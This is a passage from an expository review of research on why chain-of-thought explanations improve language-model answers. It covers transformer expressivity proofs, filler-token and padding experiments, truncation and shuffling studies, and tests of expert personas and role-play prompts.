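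These proofs all show that a certain number of steps is enough. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked how many are necessary. They studied transformers in which each attention head attends to exactly one token. Their main example was parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones.

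They proved that fixing some of the digits in the right way restricts the attention heads to a limited part of the string, so they ignore most of the remaining digits. If the chain of thought is much shorter than the string, fixing a few more digits determines every token in the chain and the answer. But changing any one of the digits that are still free changes the parity, so a short chain can't always give the right answer. The chain's length has to grow at least in proportion to the length of the string.

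This proof doesn't rely on TC⁰ and NC¹ being different. Amiri and colleagues obtained similar bounds for multiplying numbers, finding a median and deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. They also proved that, for this kind of transformer, any problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve needs either no written steps or a number at least proportional to the input's length. The cup problem needs steps. A model could skip some rows, perhaps writing one after every third swap, but twice as many swaps would still require about twice as many rows.

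### Blank tokens add width, not depth

Blank tokens have a different effect from written steps. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) studied transformers that receive blank tokens after the question. The model can process these tokens in parallel because they are all known in advance. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that if the number of blanks may grow as any fixed power of *n*, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. Researchers already knew that such a model couldn't solve problems outside TC⁰, but not that it could solve every problem in it.

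The construction uses one blank position for each combination of values that the model has to check. Suppose the question is whether a list of 20 numbers contains three that add up to 100. There are 20³ = 8,000 ways to fill three places with numbers from the list, so 8,000 blank positions can each check one combination at the same time. A further layer then checks whether any position found a match.

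Blank tokens don't help with the cup problem in the same way. A million of them would give the model more positions to compute at, but no more sequential steps for combining the swaps. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no such supply of blanks lets a fixed-depth transformer solve the cup problem for every length, although one written row per swap is enough. This is the clearest theoretical difference between the two versions of the computation hypothesis.

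A model can also gain depth by running some of its layers repeatedly, as OpenAI's Astra reportedly does. If the number of repetitions grows as log *n*, Merrill and Sabharwal's padded transformer can solve the cup problem without writing anything. Under standard conjectures, written steps are still more powerful than padding with this limited looping, but the model has to produce them one after another.

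*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) tested how much these results depend on the exact definition of a transformer. Numerical precision and the number of layers mattered most. With fixed precision, padded transformers stay within the weaker classes that lack majority votes, but adding layers still makes them more powerful.

### From the theorems to real models

The impossibility results concern inputs of unlimited length, but real questions are short. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) calculates how long an input can be for a given number of layers to handle it. For problems like the cups, 32 layers, as in some smaller language models, are enough for 107 symbols, and 80 layers are enough for about 440,000. These figures imply that every four additional layers double the length. In principle, an 80-layer model with the right weights could track five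 cups through hundreds of thousands of swaps and answer without writing any steps.

Recent upper limits calculated for real models also allow a lot of serial computation between pieces of readable text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) gives a way to calculate such limits. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applies it to Google's Gemma 4 26B A4B and finds an upper bound of 21,235 serial operations for a text of 256,000 tokens. This count includes operations within each layer, so it isn't comparable with a number of layers. A model may also use far less than the maximum.

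The egg problem needs only three operations, and none of these theorems explains why a model with dozens of layers would need to write them down. The same is true of many benchmark questions on which explanations help. Li and colleagues suggest that their theory explains why Wei and colleagues found no benefit when a model wrote dots instead of steps. It would if the questions needed more serial depth than the model had, but for short word problems, the model's lack of training with dots is at least as good an explanation.

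The proofs also show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2023 paper notes this, and adds that a limit on what any weights can do is also a limit on what a model can learn. Theorists have begun to study training too, for example in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025).

Experiments with small models suggest that training can find the solutions that the proofs show are possible, when the training examples include the steps. Feng and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on arithmetic, linear equations and two dynamic programming problems. Three-layer models trained with the steps were almost always right. Models trained to answer directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, even with five layers.

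That comparison has a weakness, because examples with steps also tell the model more about how to solve the problem. Li and colleagues controlled for this with a task equivalent to the cups, in which the model combines a series of rearrangements of five objects. They trained some models to predict every intermediate result but never let them read those results back in. These models had the extra information but not the extra serial computation, and they did much worse than models that could use their written steps. Without written steps, accuracy was usually about 20%, the same as guessing one of five positions. This is good evidence for the version of the computation hypothesis in which written steps store intermediate results, though only for small models on a task chosen to be serial.

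Written steps can make a problem easier to learn even when depth isn't the obstacle. Parity is in TC⁰, and some transformers can compute it in a single pass, but training seldom finds a solution that works on long strings. Amiri and colleagues argue that this is because changing any single digit changes the answer. Weights that compute such a function directly must be so exact that a slight change ruins them. With a chain of thought that gives the parity so far, each new token depends only on the previous result and the next digit. Their trained models still did well when the chain kept only about one step in three, but dots helped much less, even when they far outnumbered the digits.

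Liu and Lee's videos of the shell game, in which a ball lies under one of several identical cups, show that models can fail to track an object for reasons the hardness theorem doesn't cover. Liu and Lee tested current models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on videos with three objects and five swaps, and all of them did about as well as chance. Accuracy was much lower after even a single swap, and the models did no better than chance with only two objects. The theorem doesn't apply to such cases. Several models wrote out plausible lists of swaps that hadn't happened, so their trouble was in seeing the movements. When Liu and Lee trained a model called Molmo2 to write down the object's path before answering, it got more than 90% right, but the theorem can't explain why writing the path helped.

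The theorems also assume a model that already writes correct steps. Feng and colleagues say they don't explain how a particular prompt triggers a chain of thought, so the writer hypothesis could still account for that.

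## Experiments that replace, shorten or scramble the explanation

The proofs describe what a transformer could do with the best possible weights. To find out what trained models do with an explanation, researchers change the text between the question and the answer and measure how often the answer is still right.

### Dots, bare equations and late reasoning

Wei and colleagues ran their three controls on GSM8K with two Google models, LaMDA (137 billion parameters) and PaLM (540 billion). Writing out the steps more than doubled PaLM's accuracy on this benchmark.

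When the models wrote one dot for each character of the equation, they did about as well as when they answered directly. So extra positions alone don't explain the gain in these models, unless the models needed more positions than the dots provided. The equation for the egg problem, 4 × 6 − 5 + 11, has about a dozen characters, while a worked solution in full sentences might take forty tokens.

Writing only the equation barely helped on GSM8K, but it did help on easier datasets whose problems take one or two steps. Wei and colleagues concluded that GSM8K questions are too hard to translate directly into an equation. The result also fits the stored-results version of the computation hypothesis, since 4 × 6 − 5 + 11 leaves out the intermediate results, 24 and 19. But it also leaves out the sentences that explain what each number stands for, and the experiment doesn't show which omission matters.

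Placing the reasoning after the answer also brought almost no gain, so Wei and colleagues concluded that the steps do more than help the model access relevant knowledge.

They also read 50 of LaMDA's explanations that ended in a right answer, and in 48 of them every step was correct. Of 50 that ended in a wrong answer, 23 had only a minor mistake, such as a slip in the arithmetic, and the rest contained serious misunderstandings. This is weak evidence that the model uses its stored results, because right answers would also go with right steps if some problems were just easier than others.

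### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the steps

Lanham and colleagues changed explanations that the model had written itself. They gave an assistant with 175 billion parameters eight multiple-choice tests and collected 100 explanations for each question. The explanations averaged four sentences.

In one experiment, researchers cut each explanation off after every sentence in turn and asked the model for its answer each time. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the first model continued from there. In both experiments, the researchers recorded how often the answer matched the one that followed the original explanation.

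The last two columns of the table summarize these results as the area above a curve that plots agreement with the original answer against the share of the explanation left intact. A value of 0 would mean that the change never affected the answer.

| Test | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, explained | Effect of cutting | Effect of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
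| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (completing texts) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On the three science tests, the explanation changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time, so its answer was mostly determined before it wrote anything. On AQuA, the explanation changed the answer more than 60% of the time, and answers given after a shortened explanation rarely matched the final one until the last two sentences were included. The stored-results version predicts this pattern for a calculation, because the result that decides the answer comes near the end.

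An explanation can influence answers without improving them. Answers depended on the explanation more on LogiQA than on any other test except AQuA, yet LogiQA accuracy rose by only one point, so the explanations must have made nearly as many answers wrong as they corrected. On HellaSwag, they made more answers wrong than they corrected.

Adding a mistake to the explanation can show more than cutting it short if the answer follows from that particular mistake. In one AQuA problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The altered step changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, although the correct 7.2% was on the list and slightly closer to 6%. A drop in accuracy alone could mean that the mistake made the model imitate a careless writer. But a careless writer could make many different errors, and here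 the model calculated the specific number that follows from the wrong 20%. Lanham and colleagues noticed that the model often picked a nearby option in such cases, but they did not count how often.

They also had a model reword the explanations without seeing the question. Accuracy stayed almost the same, which rules out a version of the cue account in which only certain exact words help. It doesn't rule out the cue account entirely, because a good paraphrase keeps most of the content words and all of the results.

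On seven of the eight tests, writing an explanation changed the answer of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than that of the 175-billion-parameter model. On sums with two to sixteen numbers, the explanation had less influence on the answer in larger models and on easier sums. The explanation may matter most when the model can't find the answer without it.

### Filler tokens without special training

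Lanham and colleagues also replaced the explanations with groups of three dots, and they allowed longer rows of dots than Wei and colleagues had. The number of groups ranged from zero to the number of tokens in the longest of the 100 explanations for a question. Accuracy didn't rise on any of the eight tests, and it fell slightly on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA when the row of dots was long.

In *LLMs are mostly not helped by filler tokens*, Sachan (2023) had models write simple sequences such as "a b c d e" before they answered. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 2 did not improve. GPT-4 gained about ten percentage points on GSM8K, and a second version of the prompt gave a similar result. GPT-4 showed no clear gain on finding common divisors or continuing number sequences, and at most a weak gain on addition.

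The GSM8K result surprised Sachan, because word problems need steps in sequence and fillers only let a model do more in parallel. He guessed that a model might do the same unreliable addition at several positions and average out the errors. If so, fillers would make a short calculation more reliable without making a longer one possible.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, asked whether a transformer can learn to use fillers at all. They trained small models with four layers and 34 million parameters from scratch on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model gets a list of digit pairs and must decide whether it contains three pairs whose first digits sum to a multiple of 10 and whose second digits do too. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three pairs qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10.

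This puzzle suits fillers because the work splits into independent parts. Each dot's position can add up one pair of items, and the next layer can check whether a third item completes the sum. Models reached 100% accuracy with fillers, but their accuracy was low without them, even after five times as many training steps. The gap widened as the lists grew to twelve items. On a second task, matching pairs in a disguised list, models with fillers reached 94%.

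The models learned to use the dots only from a particular kind of training data. Pfau and colleagues mixed the dotted examples with written chains that listed the sum of every pair in a fixed order. These sums can also be computed in parallel at the dot positions. Models did not learn to use the dots from chains in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as they usually do in human explanations. Pfau and colleagues therefore thought that the language models of 2024 were unlikely to benefit from fillers, though they saw nothing in the architecture that would prevent it.

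### Newer models do use fillers

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later found that recent models benefit from fillers without being trained to use them. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports one of his results, in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro improved its score from 18% to 34% on questions that require linking three facts when 300 counting tokens came before the answer.

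Brauer and colleagues found that two models with public weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, were more accurate with filler text. They put dots, numbers or letters between the question and the word "Answer:", and showed each model five examples in the same format. The table gives accuracy without filler, then with it.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact and a sum | The age at which Mozart died plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
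| Two facts and a sum | The atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, added | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| A letter in a name | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Linked equations | ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21; find 3da − 79 | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Fillers placed before the question did not help. This fits the computation hypothesis, because a position can take in information only from earlier text, so the model can't use those fillers to work on the question. On the Mozart type of question, dots, counting and the alphabet helped about equally, but accuracy was about ten points lower with numbers or letters in random order. The meaning of the fillers doesn't seem to matter, as long as they don't disrupt the model's processing.

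The largest gain came on linked equations, where each step needs the one before. In the example, the model has to go from 51 to 102, 81, 243 and then 164. Fillers add no layers, but these models already have about 60, and the chain has only four operations. Brauer and colleagues read the activations of DeepSeek V3 and found the intermediate values spread over the positions of the dots. The values appeared in the same order through the layers as when the model answered directly. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The fillers seem to give the model more positions in which to do its usual direct calculation. Brauer and colleagues caution that they compared the patterns by eye and on one task.

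The gains vary widely between models. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested thirteen models on nested arithmetic and four-digit multiplication, with a count from 1 to 100 as the filler. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 46% to 57% on arithmetic and from 72% to 82% on multiplication. DeepSeek V3.2 gained seven points on multiplication and nothing on arithmetic, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B gained on neither. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30 points on arithmetic, but researchers can't insert the filler through its interface, and Baherwani and colleagues warn that selection effects may distort that figure.

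Baherwani and colleagues also found a gain that computation about the question can't explain. In a test on multiplication without worked examples, they blocked the filler positions in Qwen3-235B from reading any earlier text. The fillers still helped, even though these positions had no access to the numbers. They suggest that fillers may change how the model spreads its attention, or that moving the answer to a later position itself has an effect.

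Contrary to the older verdict, language models can now gain from fillers without special training, but fillers still don't replace an explanation. Baherwani and colleagues note that the gains are small compared with those from written steps on the same problems. The extra-positions version of the computation hypothesis therefore accounts for at most part of the effect of writing an explanation, and some of the gain from fillers may not come from extra computation.

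### Asking the question twice

Repeating the question also gives the model extra positions, but fills them with relevant text. When the model processes a token in the second copy, it can use the whole question, whereas in the first copy it can use only the text up to that token.

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, repeated the whole prompt. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, on seven benchmarks, and told the models not to reason. For three of the benchmarks they tried the answer options both before and after the question, which makes 70 comparisons. Repetition gave significantly better results in 47 and significantly worse results in none, at a fairly lenient threshold (*p* < 0.1).

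The gains were larger when the options came before the question, which fits the idea that the second copy helps by letting the model reread the options with the question in mind. They were largest on tasks that Leviathan and colleagues designed to test repetition. When asked for the 25th name in a list of 50, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite was right 21% of the time with one copy of the prompt and 97% with two.

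Replacing the second copy with periods brought no improvement, so the extra length was not the cause. This control included DeepSeek V3, which Brauer and colleagues had seen gain from dots. But Leviathan and colleagues told the models to ignore the periods, while Brauer and colleagues showed examples in which dots came before a correct answer. The two studies also used different tasks.

Part of the benefit of explaining may come from restating the question. Leviathan and colleagues observe that reasoning models often learn to repeat parts of a request before solving it. When they asked models to think step by step, sending the prompt twice made little difference, with five significant gains, one loss and 22 ties. The written steps may already provide what the second copy adds. On problems such as those in GSM8K, the steps must also provide something more, because a restated question contains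 no intermediate results.

An earlier study, *Asking Again and Again* (2024), found that repeating questions neither helped nor hurt on three question-answering benchmarks. According to Leviathan and colleagues, the study repeated only the question. If a long passage comes before the question, the model still processes that passage without access to the question.

### Wrong steps in the worked examples

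Another kind of experiment lets the model write its own steps but gives it bad examples to follow. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* rewrote every worked example in the prompt by hand. It changed both the intermediate objects, such as the numbers calculated along the way, and the language that connected them, so that hardly any valid reasoning was left.

They had expected examples with invalid steps to help little or even do harm. But according to Wang and Wei's summary, the invalid steps preserved much of the benefit of valid ones. *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2023) also describes the effect of invalid examples in earlier work as small. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh also altered worked examples in 2022, and Lanham and colleagues report that some aspects of these prompts mattered less than others for the final answer.

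The model still writes its own steps, which can be correct, so these results don't show that wrong steps do no harm. A bad example may just teach the model to write several short steps before answering.

Invalid examples are harder for the writer hypothesis to explain. Nonsensical steps suggest a careless or confused writer, so a model that continued in the same manner should do badly. The hypothesis can still hold if the layout of a worked solution suggests a competent writer even when the content is wrong, but then the content matters less than one might have thought.

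Training a model on wrong steps teaches it to produce them. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, this training lowered accuracy more on problems with more operations.

### Fixed explanations with the words out of order

Wang and Wei gave the answering model a finished explanation, so it couldn't make up for bad steps by writing its own. They used eight pairs of models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, with one model in each pair writing the explanation and the other answering.

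They shuffled all the words in some explanations, blocks of words in others (keeping the order inside each block), and whole sentences in others. The table shows the results for one pairing on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and on MATH-Hard, a set of difficult mathematics problems with open answers. The percentages in brackets are the share of the full gain that remained.

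| Text before the answer | MMLU-Pro | MATH-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| All words shuffled | 69.6% (57%) | 36.8% (41%) |
| Blocks of three words shuffled | 78.3% (83%) | 57.3% (75%) |
| Blocks of five words shuffled | 81.3% (92%) | 65.7% (89%) |
| Sentences shuffled | 83.5% (98%) | 70.8% (98%) |
| Full explanation | 84.2% | 72.3% |

Shuffling the sentences barely lowered scores on either test. Wang and Wei conclude that the overall order of the steps is not the main source of the gain, which fits their version of the cue account.

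When Wang and Wei removed the words that an explanation shared with the correct option, accuracy fell only a little. When they replaced those words with words from a wrong option, accuracy fell further, but the model switched to that option only 6–8% of the time. If the model had merely picked the option with the most matching words, it would have switched far more often. Accuracy also declined smoothly as they cut more from the end of the explanations, so the useful material was spread throughout the text.

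That smooth decline differs from what Lanham and colleagues saw on AQuA, where the last two sentences mattered most. The difference makes sense if explanations work in more than one way. On a factual question, each sentence may add a few words associated with the answer, while in algebra the final result comes near the end.

Wang and Wei's own figures are consistent with this. In another pairing of models, explanations with all their words shuffled kept about 70% of the gain on MedQA, a medical exam, 55% on MMLU-Pro and only 36% on MATH-Hard, so single words accounted for less of the gain in mathematics. The mathematical tests also often required keeping blocks of five words intact, instead of two or three, to recover half of the gain lost by shuffling single words. A complete equation such as "4 × 6 = 24" has five words if spaces separate its parts. Wang and Wei suggest that mathematical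 evidence may require local combinations of quantities, operators and intermediate expressions, which is close to the stored-results version of the computation hypothesis.

The stored-results version can also explain why sentence order matters so little. For the egg problem, the shuffled explanation might read "19 + 11 = 30. 4 × 6 = 24. 24 − 5 = 19." The three results are still there, and a model given the question can identify 30 as the final one. The model that wrote the explanation had already done the calculation in the right order. Wang and Wei tested what a model needs to use a finished explanation, so their results provide little evidence about whether order matters while a model is writing one.

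Wang and Wei ruled out simple copying on the multiple-choice tests by removing the sentences that announced the answer. In an open-ended mathematics problem, though, the last equation usually still contains the answer, so a model could copy it without following the argument or doing any arithmetic.

Wang and Wei also shuffled the words of the questions instead of the explanations. Accuracy recovered only when they kept much larger blocks of words in order than the explanations had required, so language models don't handle all scrambled text equally well. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because a model can use an intact question to make sense of a scrambled explanation but may have no similar help with a scrambled question.

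The shuffling experiments support the cue account mainly for knowledge questions. For mathematics, a better test would be to change 24 to 25 in a fixed explanation. The stored-results version predicts that the model would then answer 31, which it could not get from an association with eggs.

### Does a longer explanation help?

A prompt can set a minimum length for the explanation, such as 100 words. If accuracy rises with the minimum, the result fits every account, because a longer explanation gives the model more token positions for computation, has room for more intermediate results, looks more thorough and contains more cues. The prompt also doesn't specify what to add, so two explanations of different lengths nearly always differ in content.

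Shortening an explanation while keeping its results is more informative. In one of Wei and colleagues' worked examples, there are nine computers in a room and someone adds five on each of four days. The longer solution has four sentences and the terse one has two, but both include the intermediate result, 20, and the final result, 29. Terse examples still gave a large gain over answering directly, so most of the connecting words seem unnecessary.

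Fillers let researchers vary length without changing content. Brauer and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of fillers at first, then levelled off, and declined when the sequence became very long. DeepSeek V3's accuracy on the Mozart type of question levelled off at about 72% with 100 to 500 fillers. Extra positions thus bring diminishing returns, at least when the model has nothing to write in them.

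### When the text itself is the problem

Rows of dots and scrambled sentences are rare in training text, so a model may do badly with them because they are unfamiliar, not because they lack something an explanation provides. Lanham and colleagues suggested unfamiliarity as a reason for the slight drops in performance they saw with long rows of dots.

Baherwani and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-397B multiplied four-digit numbers correctly about 91% of the time when it answered directly after ten worked examples. With lists of animals, fruits or colours as filler, its accuracy dropped to nearly zero. The model produced long outputs instead of short answers, so the score no longer measured its ability to multiply.

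Whether filler text helps a model can depend on how familiar the model is with it. In Qwen3-235B, random numbers and the digits of pi lowered accuracy on multiplication when the prompt had no worked examples, but raised it when the prompt had ten examples containing the same fillers. Brauer and colleagues also cite Goyal and colleagues, who added special pause tokens during a model's main training and saw gains on several benchmarks. Adding the tokens only in later training gave mixed results.

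Strange text can also raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to computation. A commenter on Sachan's post suggested that odd fillers had pushed GPT-4 away from habits it learned as an assistant, and that those habits may have made it worse at mathematics. As a quick test, the commenter asked GPT-3.5 for a poem that doesn't rhyme. It succeeded in one of six attempts, and in four of five when about thirty lines of the letter "a" came first. Eleven poems are weak evidence, but the idea is another possible explanation for GPT-4's ten-point gain.

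Even deleting text can mislead, because accuracy can fall when the deleted text held nothing useful. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B to write a separate piece of text for each of two questions, then answer both. Deleting the first piece lowered accuracy on the second question from 96.5% to 94.4%, but replacing it with a single random token fully restored accuracy.

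## Experiments that change which kind of writer the model imitates

Replacing or scrambling an explanation mainly tests the computation hypothesis and the cue account. Researchers test the writer hypothesis by changing who seems to be answering, often with a short phrase such as "You are an expert in math", and checking whether accuracy changes.

### Predicting a text by modelling its author

A text contains clues about its author, and a model that uses them can better predict how the text continues. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argued that a language model can infer properties of the person likely to have written the text so far, including beliefs and goals, and that these inferences influence what it writes next. He claimed this only in "a specific, narrow sense", and noted that the models of the time still made many errors. In the same year, the pseudonymous writer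 janus set out a similar view in the essay "Simulators".

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic credit both writers as forerunners of their persona selection model. On this view, a base model can simulate many characters, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the chatbot behaves. They also describe a view, common among some developers, that later training mostly draws out abilities the base model already had. For example, a base model may be able to write good code but often writes worse code because that is the more probable continuation. According to the writer hypothesis, writing an explanation before the answer draws out careful answers in a similar way.

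Features inside a model that respond to sarcasm or secrecy in people's writing also make an assistant sarcastic or secretive when researchers add them to its activations. Lu and colleagues found a direction in the activations that represents being the Assistant. This direction already exists in base models, where it seems to represent similar human characters. Marks and colleagues warn that features carried over from the base model may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make this evidence look stronger than it is. The findings show that models represent character traits and use those representations, but not that writing an explanation makes a model more likely to imitate a better writer, or that imitating one makes its answer more accurate.

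Marks and colleagues also accept that a model's own abilities limit how well it can portray a character. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50 °C, the author may have intended the mistake or may not have known better. When an assistant miscounts the letter R in "strawberry", they think the model itself probably doesn't know the number, in which case imitating a more careful speller wouldn't help.

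It is also unclear whether a model treats its chain of thought as the Assistant's behaviour. Marks and colleagues say the chain could instead be an internal computation that helps the model simulate the Assistant. In that case, careful steps would be little evidence of how careful the Assistant is, and the writer hypothesis would no longer explain how those steps change the answer.

A model's predictions about how the Assistant character behaves can conflict with its written reasoning. Marks and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model confirmed the sum in its chain of thought, began its answer by calling the sum incorrect, and then reversed itself. They guess that the model predicts the Assistant will be knowledgeable but will also answer "No" to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions, perhaps because these look like trick questions. If so, a prediction about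 the character briefly outweighed a correct result already in the text.

### Which words bring out the steps

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, compared 16 phrases for starting a model's answer to a question. They let the model continue from each phrase, then added the resulting text to the prompt, followed by words such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the next number the model wrote as its answer. The table shows some of their results for OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems.

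| Phrase at the start of the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| First, | 77.3% |
| Let's think about this logically. | 74.5% |
| Let's think like a detective step by step. | 70.3% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | 18.7% |
| No phrase | 17.7% |
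| It's a beautiful day. | 13.1% |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3% |

The result for "First," is hard to explain with the writer hypothesis. The word is weak evidence of how careful or competent the writer is, but it begins a series of steps, and it worked almost as well as the best phrase. Detectives tend to be careful, yet adding one to "Let's think step by step" lowered accuracy by eight points. Kojima and colleagues conclude that phrases help if they encourage the model to reason. However, the accuracy figures don't show how many steps followed each phrase, and people who begin with "First," may be more methodical than average.

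Both hypotheses can explain the low score for the instruction to give an incorrect answer. The model may have imitated someone who gets things wrong on purpose, or it may have written a false step and calculated from it.

Kojima and colleagues also gave the model worked examples from a different subject. Carefully explained common-sense questions raised accuracy on MultiArith only from 17.7% to 27.0%, while arithmetic examples raised it to 88.2%. However, the common-sense examples ended in a choice between lettered options, and MultiArith answers are numbers. On the algebra test AQuA, which also has lettered options, the same examples produced more than half of the gain from same-subject examples. If examples helped mainly by suggesting a careful writer, the common-sense ones should have helped more on MultiArith, but the answer format matters so much that the experiment can't isolate the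 effect of care.

The step-by-step phrase didn't help with common-sense questions. When the model was asked directly where a well-used toy car is likely to be, it correctly chose a child's room. With the phrase added, it reasoned that a child's room is in a house and chose the house. If the phrase made the model imitate a generally more competent writer, it should have helped with these questions too, unless careful people overthink them.

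### Role-play may bring out steps as well

A prompt can also assign the model a role. Kong and colleagues tested this on twelve benchmarks in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (2023). They used one prompt that set the role and another that gave a reply in that role. On most of the benchmarks, role-play beat both an ordinary prompt and "Let's think step by step".

Kong and colleagues describe role-play as an implicit trigger for chain of thought, which makes this result weaker evidence for the writer hypothesis than it first appears. If a model playing a mathematics teacher writes out its steps because teachers do, its answer may be right because of the steps rather than directly because of the persona. At least one of the roles was also not a plausible writer. For problems about tossing a coin, the model had to play the coin, and it can't have learned from its training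 texts how accurately coins answer questions.

A better test would assign a role, forbid written steps and check that the model wrote none. In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave six models expert roles without asking for steps or forbidding them, and compared the results with those from an ordinary prompt. All six models improved on TriviaQA, by between 0.8 and 4.5 points. On AQuA the changes ranged from a loss of one point to a gain of 13, and on the science test OpenBookQA from a loss of 14 to a gain of 20. But this was not a comparison of direct answers, because the models could still write steps without being asked. Khan and colleagues cut the reasoning from the sample responses they printed, including the one to an ordinary prompt.

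In their main experiment, Khan and colleagues combined expert roles with step-by-step wording in 20 models on seven benchmarks. The largest gain was on AQuA, where the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 12B rose from 23% to 67%. The 23% probably understates the model's ability at algebra, because guessing among AQuA's five options gives 20% and the same model scored 85% on the mathematics problems in GSM8K without a role. Khan and colleagues' software took the first text that fitted the answer format as the answer, so much of the apparent gain may come from responses that were easier to process.

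Results with unsuitable roles suggest the same problem. When Gemma 2 9B played a poet, its accuracy on AQuA fell from 56% to 4%, far below the 20% or so expected from guessing. The model probably wrote something that the software couldn't score.

Khan and colleagues also replaced "expert" with "amateur", and scores fell in all 18 comparisons, by 4.5% on average, as the writer hypothesis predicts. However, they started from the role and wording that had worked best for each model, so almost any change was likely to lower the score. Replacing "expert" with "top" lowered it in 16 of the 18 comparisons, by an average of 2.6%, although a top mathematician should be as good as an expert one. The difference between the two drops, about two points, is a fairer estimate of the effect of stated competence. They report no significance tests for individual models and tasks.

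### Expert personas hardly change accuracy

More careful studies find small or mixed effects. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 27 tasks covering factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Personas with relevant expertise improved accuracy or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. But when Gemma 2 27B played an expert in a very narrow field, it got significantly worse on 22% of the tasks, twice as many as it improved on.

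Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tested whether accuracy rises with the persona's stated competence. Across all models, each extra level of education raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, each step closer to the subject of the question by 0.2 points, and each further degree of specialisation by 0.8 points. The writer hypothesis predicts effects in this direction, but they are much smaller than the gain from "Let's think step by step" on MultiArith.

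Even the effect of specialisation may have another cause. A second model chose a suitable field of expertise for each question, and the narrowest fields could be as specific as the properties of the ceiling function, which rounds a number up. Such a persona contains a hint about which mathematics the question needs, and that hint may be why it helps, as expected under the cue account.

Details unrelated to ability sometimes mattered more. Luz de Araujo and colleagues told models that they had a certain name or favourite colour, and in the worst case accuracy fell by almost 30 points. That figure is for the most harmful of twelve names or six colours, so it exaggerates the typical effect. But it shows that a persona prompt can change accuracy for reasons unrelated to the writer's competence, and researchers who try only one wording could easily mistake such a change for an effect of expertise.

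In one attempt to make models less sensitive to irrelevant details, Luz de Araujo and colleagues had a model answer without a persona, then revise that answer in the role of a persona. Accuracy followed the persona's stated competence less closely, even in the largest models. They think the first answer acted as an anchor. If the model relied mainly on its picture of the writer, an uneducated persona should have spoiled good answers more often. The result suggests that text already written can matter more than who is supposedly writing, although a model could also just copy its first answer.

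*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports that expert personas lowered accuracy on MMLU exam questions, from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest expert description and 66.3% with the longest. The writer hypothesis predicts the opposite order, because a longer description should make it clearer that the writer is an expert. Hu and colleagues suggest that persona text makes the model focus more on following instructions and less on recalling facts.

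In one example, Mistral 7B was asked for the probability that two dice show a total of at least 3. Without a persona, it answered 35/36, which is correct because only a double one gives a lower total. When given the persona of a mathematics expert, it wrongly wrote that nine outcomes give a total below 3.

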